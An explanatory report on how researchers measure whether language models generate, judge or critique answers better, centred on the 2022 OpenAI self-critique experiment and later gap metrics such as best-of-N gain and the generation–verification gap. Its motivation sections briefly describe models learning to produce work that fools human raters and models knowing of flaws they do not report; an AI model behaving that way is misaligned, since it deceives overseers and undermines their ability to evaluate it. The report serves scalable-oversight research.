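# Measuring whether language models generate, judge or critique answers better

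## Generating, judging and critiquing an answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which short piece of text is likely to come next. Researchers call it generation when a model answers a question, discrimination when it judges whether an answer, its own or someone else's, is good, and critique when it describes what is wrong with the answer. Much of the literature calls discrimination "judging" or "verification". A model may be better at one of these tasks than another, and researchers have been trying to measure these differences since 2022.

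*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, was the first attempt to put all three abilities on one scale. It introduces them with a short story from the internet. The narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." Steve is the standard player character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, and a child who wonders why the king is so different. The judgement is that this answer contains a flaw, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

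Most of that answer is fine, and a reader who skimmed the last line of the story would probably accept it. If told only that the answer was "flawed", that reader would have to go back to the beginning of the story to look for the problem. The critique takes a few seconds to check because the reader knows what to look for.

### Counting each ability

In an invented example, suppose a model answers the question about the setting 100 times. The answers differ because the model draws each piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Sixty answers mention the game and are sound, and 40 leave it out. The usual measure of generation is the average quality of a sampled answer, here 60 percent. Where quality comes in degrees, people can rate each answer, say from 1 to 7, and average the ratings.

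A judge, which may be the same model, then reads the 100 answers and passes or rejects each one without having to say why. It passes 54 of the 60 correct answers, so its acceptance rate of correct answers (the true positive rate) is 90 percent. It rejects 28 of the 40 wrong ones, so its rejection rate of wrong answers (the true negative rate) is 70 percent. Either rate means little without the other. A judge that passes everything can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, yet it classifies 60 of the 100 answers correctly here, and would classify 90 correctly if 90 of the answers were correct. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, is 80 percent for the judge in the example and 50 percent for the one that passes everything, regardless of the mix of correct and wrong answers.

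People also use judges to choose between answers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, best-of-N, in which the model produces N answers, a judge ranks them, and the user keeps the top one. If N = 2 and we draw 100 pairs from the model above, then on average both answers are sound in 36 pairs, both are flawed in 16, and only one is sound in the other 48. The judge can affect the result only in those 48 pairs. If it picks at random, the user ends up with 60 sound answers, the same as the model achieves without a judge. A perfect judge raises this to 84, and a judge that picks correctly in 36 of the 48 mixed pairs raises it to 72.

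Critique has to be scored separately from judging. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as the capacity to identify flaws in a model's responses, and a critique counts only if the flaw is real. Suppose the model writes one critique for each of the 40 flawed summaries. If 20 point out the missing video game and the other 20 object to something that is correct, the model scores 50 percent. As a judge it rejected 28 of these summaries, so it rejected at least eight whose fault its critique did not name. The model should also be tested on sound answers, because a model that has to critique every answer will complain about good ones, and some of those complaints may convince a hurried reader.

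Every count so far assumes that we know which 60 summaries are sound. The standard used to decide this is called the ground truth. It can be a known solution, as with an examination question, or a program that checks the answer, as with the sum of two six-digit numbers. For a summary, it usually has to come from human raters, who make mistakes. Suppose they skim and overlook the missing game in 10 of the 40 flawed summaries. They then count 70 sound summaries, which raises the model's generation score from 60 to 70 percent. A flawless judge, which accepts the 60 sound summaries and rejects the 40 flawed ones, now appears to reject 10 good summaries, so its acceptance rate drops to 60 out of 70, about 86 percent. The raters' mistakes make the model look better at generating and worse at judging than it is.

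### Why judging might be easier, and why it might not

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Filling the grid can take an hour, but checking a full grid only means looking through 27 rows, columns and boxes for a repeated digit. Computer science makes a related distinction between two classes of problems. P contains, roughly, the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that fast. For example, nine on/off switches have 512 possible settings, and each further switch doubles the number, but checking whether one setting meets a list of conditions takes a single reading of the list. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, although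 nobody has proved it. Saunders and colleagues invoke the comparison between P and NP when they argue that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote that paper, made the broader case that evaluating is easier than generating in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review, and notes that separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77 percent of the time. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on about 62 percent of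 them, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Still, the reviews provide some signal about a paper's quality, with around a hundredth of the effort needed to produce it.

But the advantage depends heavily on the task, as examples using hash functions show. A hash function turns a file into a short scrambled code. If the task is to compute a given file's code, the obvious way to check the answer is to compute it again, so checking takes as much work as generating. If the task is to find a file that yields a given code, checking takes one computation, while finding the file takes an enormous search. Saunders and colleagues use these two tasks to show how much the gap between generating and checking can vary. Leike gives an example where checking is harder: hashing a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given code came from a picture of a dog is very hard. For a more ordinary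 task, Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

How hard an answer is to judge also depends on what the judge has available. Anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem using the answer key, but without it they may have to solve the problem first. Leike raises a similar doubt about code. If the code might do damage, the reviewer cannot simply run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

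Being able to judge an answer does not guarantee being able to critique it either. Saunders and colleagues expect models to recognise more flaws than they can put into words, just as people easily tell cats from dogs but would struggle to explain why a certain cat is not a dog. They are less sure whether to expect models to critique better than they generate. It is easier to say what is wrong with a bad plot than to write a good one, but someone who smiles well in photographs may be unable to say why another person's smile looks false.

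*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* argues that self-critique is likely to be hard because a model that could see the flaw in an answer would presumably not have written it. This argument is strongest for mistakes that a model makes every time. The model in the example above gets the setting right in 60 draws out of 100, so it can produce the right answer, and the 40 failures may be partly due to an unlucky opening sentence that the rest of the text had to follow. When the model judges an answer, it reads the whole text at once and doesn't have to continue from the opening sentence.

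Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, accept that people often find it easier to recognise a good solution than to devise one, but suggest that language models may lack this advantage because of how they are trained. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Given half of a mathematician's solution, it improves its score by continuing as the mathematician did, and it doesn't have to judge whether a finished solution is correct. The training therefore resembles generation more than discrimination, which means telling good solutions from bad ones. This is a hypothesis, and the models they compared to test it differed in their training data and in other ways too.

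*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) argues that a model trained directly to reproduce expert work might learn to produce it without understanding it, whereas a human expert normally has to understand the subject first. Specifically, the paper claims that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will understand such work better by a clear margin. This could be true even if the model judges better than it generates, as long as that gap is larger for the person.

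Both arguments probably make pre-training sound narrower than it is. The training text includes code reviews, corrected homework and forum disputes over who made a mistake, and predicting corrections gives a model some practice in judging. Developers also train models further after pre-training, often by rewarding whole answers that pass a check. How much judgement a model learns from this training is hard to work out from first principles, so researchers have had to measure it.

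### Why people measure the gaps

The original motive was a worry that human raters would miss flaws in a model's answers. Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers and then making the highly rated kind more frequent. If the raters miss a certain type of flaw, the training rewards answers that contain it, and the model can learn to produce work that looks good to the raters but is wrong. This gets worse as the work gets harder, since checking a long program or an obscure factual claim takes time and expertise. The general problem of giving useful feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate is called scalable oversight.

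Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help people by pointing out flaws itself. Finding a bug in a program is hard, but confirming one that somebody has reported is much easier, and the same is true of a summary that is missing the word "Minecraft". The model can only help this way if it can put the flaw into words, so they were particularly interested in the difference between discrimination and critique. Leike interprets a large difference as a sign that a model has information about flaws in its answers that it does not give when people ask for it.

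Another motive is self-improvement, in which a developer has a model produce many answers and pick out the best, then trains it on those. Jiang and colleagues treat better discrimination than generation as a condition for this to work reliably. The pairs above show why, since answers picked at random are on average no better than the rest. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that the advantage of verifying over generating underlies many recent advances in self-improvement and reasoning.

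When two abilities are measured on the same scale, the difference between them is called a gap. The generation–discrimination gap is discrimination minus generation, the generation–critique gap is critique minus generation, and the discrimination–critique gap is discrimination minus critique. These names vary a lot between authors. For example, the survey page *Generator-Validator Gap* uses both "generator-validator gap" and "generation-verification asymmetry" for much the same pattern.

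Researchers disagree about whether models are usually better at generating answers or verifying them. Davidson and colleagues start from the premise that models often verify more reliably than they generate, while *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) challenges the assumption that verifying is easier. This raises the question of whether a given gap is real or produced by the measurement. Careless raters can shift both scores, as in the example above, and so can the test itself. A judge that has to compare several long answers and reply in a prescribed format may get the format wrong, and according to the survey page, some apparent gaps may come partly from such demands.

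An increase from 60 sound answers to 72, if it is real, is a good reason to let the judge choose on questions like these. It is much harder to say whether the size of the increase also shows how far to trust that judge on a question where nobody has the ground truth.

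## The 2022 experiment that first measured the gaps

Saunders and colleagues based their comparison on summarising what a text says about one topic, a task that most people can do well. Contractors, called "labelers" in the paper, wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They usually included a topic that the text did not cover, for which the right response was to leave the answer blank.

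The team then fine-tuned language models on this material, which means training them further after pre-training, here to imitate what the labelers had written. The team first trained a model to write summaries. Labelers rated each of its summaries from 1 to 7 and listed the flaws they found, and the team trained the next model to write such critiques as well. In a last round, labelers marked which of the model's critiques were valid.

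The labels for judging came from the same work. The team counted a summary as sound if the labeler wrote no critique of it, and labelers had to write one whenever they gave a rating below 7. "Flawed" in this experiment therefore means that a labeler criticized something in the summary, however small.

### One model for all the tasks

The finished model could write a summary, say whether a summary had flaws, write a critique, say whether a critique was valid, and rewrite a summary to fix a flaw. The team trained it on all these tasks together to compare abilities within a single model. If one model wrote the summaries and another wrote the critiques, a gap might only show that one understood stories better. With joint training, the model should be able to point out in a critique any mistake it can detect when judging.

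However, joint training did not use equal numbers of examples for each task. The training set for topic-based summaries contained 6,235 examples of answering, 31,279 of judging and 15,277 of critiquing. There were about twice as many judgements as critiques, although a critique contains many more words to learn from than a "yes" or "no". This imbalance could explain some of the difference between judging and critiquing, but the paper does not test other proportions.

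The team asked the model whether a summary had any flaws, then divided the probability it gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the result, which falls between 0 and 1, the critiqueability score. A high score means the model predicts that a labeler would find a flaw. A similar score for critiques, the helpfulness score, is the model's estimate of how likely a critique is to be valid.

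When the model writes a critique, the "yes" is already part of its input, so it has to criticize even a perfect summary. In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, the task is to name three ways of accompanying Bach's motets, and the summary lists them. The critiqueability score is only 0.178, but the model still criticizes the summary for not being a complete sentence and for having unclear pronouns. The labeler rejected these critiques.

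The team repeated the training with five pre-trained models of varying ability. The models differed in pre-training data and in other ways besides size, so ranking them by number of parameters would not have been fair. The team instead ranked them by how well they predicted the labelers' text after fine-tuning, and "scale" in the paper refers to this ranking. A trend across five such models is weaker evidence than a trend across models that differ only in size.

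### Four tasks with a known answer

Because labelers make mistakes, the team added four tasks on which a program can check both answers and critiques. They call these tasks synthetic and the checking program an oracle.

| Task | What the model has to produce | What counts as a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that meet every condition in a list | A condition that the values break |
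| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it |

In the paper's addition example, the model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Anyone can confirm this by adding one column and checking for a carry, which takes less work than redoing the sum. The team chose all four tasks so that a critique would be easier to check than an answer. They also adjusted the difficulty, for instance by changing the number of digits, so that most of the models could do the tasks some of the time.

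For each synthetic task, the models first trained on 100,000 correct answers. The team then added 100,000 examples of judging, half of them with wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. Each of the five models produced its own wrong answers, so each learned to judge and critique a different set of mistakes. This makes trends with scale harder to interpret than on the summary task, where all five models trained on the same data.

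### How the paper defines the three scores

Saunders and colleagues express all three abilities as the quality of the answers that a user ends up with:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of one sampled answer.
- D, for discrimination, is the average quality after the model samples two answers and keeps the one with the lower critiqueability score.
- C, for critique, is the average quality after the model samples two answers and writes a critique of each, and the user keeps the answer whose critique is less severe according to a human.

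The definitions work for any number of answers, but the main results use best-of-2. Suppose the model writes two summaries of the Minecraft story, and only one mentions the game. For D, the model might score the incomplete summary 0.8 and the other 0.3, so the user keeps the other. For C, the model might write that the incomplete summary should mention the video game and that the other one is too long. A labeler agrees that the omission is a serious flaw but dismisses the complaint about length, so the user keeps the summary that mentions the game. If the model had instead criticized the incomplete summary's punctuation, the labeler might have dismissed both critiques, leaving no reason to prefer either summary.

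Measuring judgement through a choice between two answers has two advantages over counting correct verdicts. First, the choice depends only on which answer gets the better score. The five models write summaries of different quality, so if verdicts were counted, a judge that says "flawed" too often could look worse on a strong model's summaries for that reason alone. Second, both answers are to the same question, so recognising hard questions doesn't improve a judge's result.

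The team measured the quality of the chosen summaries in three ways: the average rating from 1 to 7, the share in which labelers found no flaw, and how often labelers preferred the chosen summary to a fresh sample from the same model. This last measure, the win rate, is always 50 percent for G and can't exceed 75 percent for best-of-2. On the synthetic tasks, the oracle marks each answer right or wrong.

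The paper abbreviates the three gaps as GD (D minus G), GC (C minus G) and CD (D minus C). G is the result of choosing at random, so a positive gap means only that the model's judgements (GD) or critiques (GC) are better than chance, which doesn't require much skill. The CD gap is more informative because it compares two ways of choosing between answers.

### Which gaps were positive

The GD and GC gaps were positive throughout, except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, meaning the model's own yes-or-no judgement picked better answers than its critiques did. It was negative for the other three tasks (addition, RACE and Alphabetize), where critiques did better. The main text doesn't give the sign of the Alphabetize gap, but Appendix C.3.1 lists it as negative. The paper plots most of the gaps but doesn't give their sizes as numbers.

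For summaries, the CD gap stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE. The paper finds no consistent pattern overall.

Larger models can improve at critiquing even if the gap stays constant. Labelers rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful more often, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Labelers found nothing to criticise in over 30 percent of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15 percent for the worst. The GD and GC gaps may both have grown slightly with scale, in which case judging and critiquing improved by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

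OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that models judge their own answers better than they critique them, and that the difference did not appear to shrink for larger models. This is correct for summaries, but the announcement doesn't mention the four synthetic tasks, and the result was reversed on three of them.

### The help that critiques get from the oracle

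The negative gaps may be largely a product of how the paper defines C. When the model critiques an answer, a human or the oracle checks whether the critique is valid before it affects the choice, but nobody checks the model's verdict when it judges an answer. A critic can therefore raise an objection it has little confidence in, because the check will reject the objection if it is wrong. Saunders and colleagues warn that C thus involves a search against the ground truth and D does not, so a negative CD gap is to be expected on simple tasks.

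On RACE, a critic that guesses blindly can outscore a judge that does the same. Suppose an answer covers two questions with four options each, and exactly one of its choices is wrong. A guessing critic will pick the wrong choice half the time and then name the correct option a third of the time, so the oracle confirms one critique in six. If this answer is paired with an entirely correct one, the oracle rejects every critique of the correct answer, which therefore wins whenever the guess about the flawed answer succeeds. In the other five-sixths of cases, the oracle confirms neither critique and the choice is random. The critic ends up with the correct answer in about 58 percent of these pairs without reading the passage, while a guessing judge gets 50 percent.

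The team proposes a fairer comparison in which the model assesses its own critiques, without help from a human or oracle. The user keeps the answer whose critique has the lower helpfulness score. The team suspects that this version would fall below D on addition, Alphabetize and RACE, but did not test it on those tasks because they had not trained the synthetic-task models to assess critiques. They also suggest that critiques might do better even in a fair comparison, because writing out an objection may help a model to judge, as working through a problem in writing does, and because a critique uses more computation than a single "yes" or "no".

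They expect the oracle's help to matter less for larger models, because checking a critique is easy compared with finding one. They also regard that help as a real benefit of having a person involved. C is roughly the right measure of how useful critiques are to a human reviewer, but the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks are weak evidence about whether the model itself is better at critiquing or judging.

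The positive gap for summaries is more convincing in this respect, since the critiques did worse even though a human checked them, but it has other weaknesses. The paper points out that a judge might recognise a labeler's writing style in a summary and have learned that this labeler's summaries often contain flaws. It could then choose well without finding any flaw that could be described in a critique. More generally, the judge learned from labelers' verdicts, and labelers also decided whether it had chosen well. If they consistently overlook a certain kind of flaw, a judge that has learned to overlook it too will look better than it is.

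The positive gap for 3-SAT doesn't depend on human raters. It is slightly odd, because the most direct way to tell that a set of values fails is to find a condition it breaks, and that condition is the critique. Perhaps the model recognized patterns that often go with failure without checking each condition.

### Giving the critic more attempts

The basic version of C uses only one critique per answer, which may understate how well the model can critique. A summary can have several flaws, and a single critique might mention a spelling mistake when an important event is missing. The appendix therefore reports a test in which the model writes eight critiques of each summary.

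In one variant, a human reads all eight critiques, and the most severe valid one counts. In another, the model picks the critique with the highest helpfulness score of the eight, and the human sees only that one. Both variants chose better summaries than the basic version, and reading all eight worked better than reading the model's pick. Critiques still seemed to fall short of direct judgement, so having only one attempt accounts for part of the CD gap on summaries, but probably not all of it.

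The variants without a human are harder to interpret. Using the helpfulness score of a single critique worked about as well as having a human rate its severity. The appendix reports no clear benefit here from taking the best of eight critiques, but a figure caption says it seems to help large models. The results are noisy, so both may be fair readings of the same graph.

The team also kept one critique per answer and increased the number of answers to choose from. When they selected by critiques, best-of-4 was consistently better than best-of-2, but best-of-8 was possibly worse than best-of-4, even though a good selector should do better with more answers. This can happen because a larger set is more likely to contain a flawed answer that the critic finds hard to fault, and selecting by critique favours such answers. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their critique models are not robust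 as discriminators, although they describe the drop from four to eight as noisy. The gains from selecting by critique did not appear to grow with model size, while the gains from direct judgement seemed to grow slightly.

### Misleading answers against honest ones

All the results on summaries above depend on labelers noticing flaws. The team reduced this problem in one further test by using pairs of summaries. For each pair, a labeler wrote an honest summary and then a deliberately misleading one, with a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find. The team therefore knew which summary was worse without relying on another reader to notice the flaw.

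The experiment was meant to try out a simple form of debate, a proposed training method in which models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. In the two-step version, one model gives an answer, another critiques it, and the judge accepts the answer only if the critique fails. Before training anything this way, the team wanted to know whether the strength of the best critique was a good guide to which answer was honest. Their largest model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the team compared the highest helpfulness score among them with the model's direct critiqueability score.

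Choosing by critiques became more accurate as the model wrote more of them, but it never matched direct judgement. Its accuracy appeared to level off, which suggests that more critiques would not have closed the gap. On this task, the simple form of debate would therefore probably have provided a worse training signal than human verdicts on the summaries themselves.

The team gives reasons not to generalise too far from this. The helpfulness score measures whether a critique is valid, not how serious the flaw is, so a correct complaint about wording could score higher than a slightly less certain one about a false claim. Summaries are also easy enough that labelers' mistakes may come mostly from occasional carelessness, which averages out over a large training set. Debate might help more on tasks where people are misled in the same way each time.

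A year later, Leike described the gap differently to the podcast host Filan (2023), in *24*. In his version, someone plants a subtle flaw in an answer, and the developers train a model to tell the altered version from the original. They then compare the model's accuracy with how often its critiques mention the planted flaw. The 2022 paper's main results instead compare the quality of chosen answers and don't count how many known flaws the critiques name, so it is worth checking which version a quoted "discriminator–critique gap" refers to.

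### Do the critiques help people?

Even critiques that select answers less well than direct judgement may help a person find flaws. The paper's other main experiment tested this. Labelers received a summary of a long text and wrote down as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, with the most promising at the top, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, labelers working honestly, and labelers trying to mislead.

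With the model's critiques, labelers found about 50 percent more flaws. They criticized 78 percent of the model's summaries, up from 54 percent, and gave an average rating of 4.9, down from 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though the number of major and critical ones also rose.

These figures could be misleading, because a labeler who sees a list of plausible complaints may accept some that are wrong. The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better check, because each writer recorded the intended flaw and later checked whether other labelers had found it. For example, one text describes how Israeli soldiers came to take away the father of a girl named Yafa, and the misleading summary says that they took her mother. Labelers found the intended flaw 45±5 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27±5 percent without. The margins are one standard error. If we treat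 the two groups as independent, the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

The researchers also checked whether the labelers' critiques were valid. They accepted 71 percent of the critiques written with assistance and 73 percent of those written without it, so the additional critiques were about as good as the rest. With assistance, the average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

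In an Alignment Forum commentary with the same title as the announcement, *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team also considers the misleading summaries the cleanest test in the paper. The commentator calls the paper probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach works in practice. That seems fair, since labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws even when shown eight critiques.

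The paper also tests whether critiques help the model improve its own work. Large models improved their summaries by revising them, while small models gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. That advantage may have disappeared when more computation was spent on revising without a critique, by making eight revisions and keeping the best.

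### The limitations that the authors state

The most important limitation for measuring the gaps is that summaries have no ground truth. Labelers agreed about 75 percent of the time when they compared two answers, and about as often when they compared two critiques. Chance agreement would be 50 percent. The similar rates suggest that critiques of summaries are no easier to assess than the summaries, although the case for using critiques depends on their being easier. The team also admits that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

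The task was also easy. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so the model had little room to help, and the results may not carry over to harder tasks. For some questions, every critique may be at least as hard to check as the answer. The paper's example is how to solve climate change, where any serious objection is likely to raise economic questions that are just as hard. People with different tastes may object to different things, so that no answer satisfies everyone. A model may also detect problems that it cannot put into words, in which case the CD gap could remain large even after much more work on critiques.

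Finally, the models had learned only by imitating people, so they were unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. The team did not know whether their trends would hold under reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They also warned that the experiment is hard to repeat because it takes large models, several rounds of training and a lot of human work.

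Later researchers have addressed several of these points. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's successor to the experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original experiment's, to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one, so raters had a known flaw to look for. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. However, the model reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues also caution that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

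*FindTheFlaws* (2025) addresses the lack of ground truth with expert-annotated solutions, some flawed and some not. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses two stages of reinforcement learning to train a model first to detect errors and then to give suggestions that help correct them. In one example, the model can detect an error after the first stage, but it offers a suggestion that leads to a correct answer only after the second. Better critiques alone do not show that the CD gap has closed, since the same training may also improve the model's judgement. To find out, researchers would have to let the newer models choose between the same answers both by direct judgement and by critique.

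## Putting the three abilities on one scale

The simplest way to compare judging with generating is to subtract the share of a model's answers that are correct from the share of its verdicts that are correct. Davidson and colleagues define a difference of this kind for a model that judges its own answers. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p and accepts a share t of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct with probability pt + (1−p)(1−f), so the difference is pt + (1−p)(1−f) − p.

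Subtracting generation accuracy from judging accuracy is an unfair comparison because the two have different chance levels. A model that guesses the answer to an open question will almost never be right, but one that guesses whether a given answer is correct will be right half the time. It can do even better if it knows what share of the answers are correct. When only 10 percent of the generated answers are correct, a judge that rejects everything is right 90 percent of the time, so judging accuracy is 80 points higher than generation accuracy. When 90 percent are correct, a judge that accepts everything is also right 90 percent of the time, so the difference is zero.

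To score how well a model checks users' claims, Davidson and colleagues take its accuracy and subtract that of the trivial strategy of always giving the more common verdict. If a tenth of the claims are wrong, a judge has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to score above zero. In their experiments, they give correct and wrong claims equal total weight, so judging accuracy becomes balanced accuracy and the trivial strategy scores 50 percent. Balanced accuracy works well for comparing judges, but subtracting answer accuracy from it mixes two different scales, because 80 percent on yes-or-no verdicts may take much less skill than 80 percent on open questions.

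In 2022, Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by expressing every ability as the quality of the answer a user ends up with. Most of the scales below do the same, but they can still give very different numbers for the same judge.

### The gain from choosing between two answers

Best-of-2 is the easiest case to work out. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, the model has the same chance p of being right on every question, and it draws its two answers independently. Both are right with probability p², both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1−p). The judge can only make a difference in this last case. If a is its chance of ranking the right answer above the wrong one, with a tie counting as half, the kept answer is right with probability

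p² + 2p(1−p)a.

Subtracting p gives the gain over a single answer:

gain = p(1−p)(2a−1).

In the example at the start of the report, 60 percent of the summaries were sound and one judge chose correctly in 36 of 48 mixed pairs, so p = 0.6 and a = 0.75. The formula gives a gain of 12 points, from 60 to 72 percent. A judge that chooses at random has a = 0.5 and produces no gain. A perfect judge produces a gain of p(1−p), which is at most 25 points.

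With a = 0.8, the gain is 15 points at p = 0.5 but only 5.4 points at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. The judge is equally good in all three cases. The gain is smaller at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 because only 18 percent of the pairs are mixed, compared with 50 percent at p = 0.5.

The standard name for a is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the judge only accepts or rejects, a equals its balanced accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones picks the right answer in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of mixed pairs, picks the wrong one in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent, and gives both the same verdict in the remaining 34 percent. Splitting the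 ties evenly gives 63 + 17 = 80 percent, which is also the mean of the judge's 90 percent acceptance rate for correct answers and 70 percent rejection rate for wrong ones. A reader can therefore estimate a best-of-2 gain from a paper that reports only these two rates.

For larger N, a alone is not enough to determine the result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for keeping the top-scoring of N answers, which reduces to the expression above when N = 2. As N grows, the result depends increasingly on the highest scores. A few wrong answers with extremely high scores barely change a, but one of them is likely to appear among 100 samples and be selected.

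Best-of-N gain is a good scale for measuring how much a judge helps in practice. It also indicates whether the judge would provide a useful training signal, and Saunders and colleagues point out that it does so without requiring anyone to train a model. They suggest that the gain can turn negative when developers have optimised the generator too hard against the judge, because the remaining mistakes are the ones the judge misses.

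The win rate is useful when quality has no natural unit, because raters only have to say which of two answers they prefer. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals 50 percent plus half the gain, so a 15-point gain becomes a win rate of 57.5 percent. The ceiling of 1 − 1/(2N) that Saunders and colleagues give, 75 percent for best-of-2, fits a comparison with an answer drawn from the same N candidates. With two candidates, the judge's choice is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a tie, and a perfect judge wins the other half. Against a separately drawn third answer, a perfect judge would win only two times in three, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the comparison answer came from.

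DG-DIFF, the scale that Jiang and colleagues introduced, is a best-of-4 gain. The model writes four answers to a question and then picks one. Its discrimination score is the average quality of the answers it picks, and its generation score is the average quality of answers picked at random from the same four. Because both scores use the same candidates, they have the same upper and lower limits, and a lucky set of answers raises both. If the model's reply doesn't name a valid option, Jiang and colleagues give it the score of the worst candidate, so a negative DG-DIFF may partly reflect trouble with the reply format.

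### One judge on three sets of answers

A developer who wants training data can keep every answer the judge accepts, rather than picking one per question. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its measure around this use. It defines the generation–verification gap as the average quality of a model's answers after reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus the average quality before. In most of the paper's experiments, the weight is 1 for answers whose score reaches a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the reweighting is a filter.

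For right-or-wrong answers, the filter keeps a share s = pt + (1−p)f of all answers, and a share pt/s of those kept is correct. Subtracting p and simplifying gives

gap = p(1−p)(t−f)/s.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, 2a−1 equals t−f, so this is the best-of-2 gain divided by the share of answers the judge accepts. The table shows the judge from above (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) on three sets of answers. The last row gives the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room for improvement, 1−p.

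| Measure | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | 72% | 80% | 88% |
| Judging accuracy minus answer accuracy | +62 points | +30 points | −2 points |
| Judging accuracy minus the trivial strategy | −18 points | +30 points | −2 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best-of-2 gain | 5.4 points | 15 points | 5.4 points |
| Correct answers after filtering | 25% | 75% | 96.4% |
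| Generation–verification gap | 15 points | 25 points | 6.4 points |
| Relative gap | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates in every column, but only balanced accuracy stays the same. Subtracting answer accuracy makes judging look far easier than generating at p = 0.1 and slightly harder at p = 0.9, although filtering improves the answers in both cases. Correcting for the trivial strategy instead understates the judge's usefulness at p = 0.1. The corrected score is negative because the judge is right less often than one that rejects everything, yet filtering with it raises the share of correct answers from 10 to 25 percent. The corrected score is useful to someone who acts on every verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The gain from filtering is more useful to someone who can discard most of the answers.

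The gap also leaves out the chance that the judge rejects every answer. At p = 0.1 the judge accepts only 36 answers in 100, so a user who asks for one answer will usually get none. If having no answer counts as a failure, Iyengar's formula for choosing at random among the accepted answers gives a success rate of (pt/s)(1−(1−s)^N). For this judge, the rate is 9 percent with one sample, which is worse than the 10 percent without a judge, and almost 25 percent with ten samples. The generation–verification gap is therefore the gain a user approaches as the number of samples grows, and it is most relevant to developers who can generate as many answers as they like.

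The gap also depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Song and colleagues tried four thresholds on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using a judge that scores each answer by the probability it assigns to the word "Correct". For one model, Qwen-1.5 14B, the gap ranged from −5.6 to +2.4 points, so published gaps are hard to compare when their thresholds aren't reported.

### Dividing by the room for improvement

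Song and colleagues introduced the relative gap because the absolute gap is bound to be small for a strong generator. If 99 percent of answers are correct, judging can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and they expect the remaining mistakes to be subtle and hard to detect. The relative gap divides the absolute gap by the room for improvement, which makes results easier to compare when accuracy is near 100 percent.

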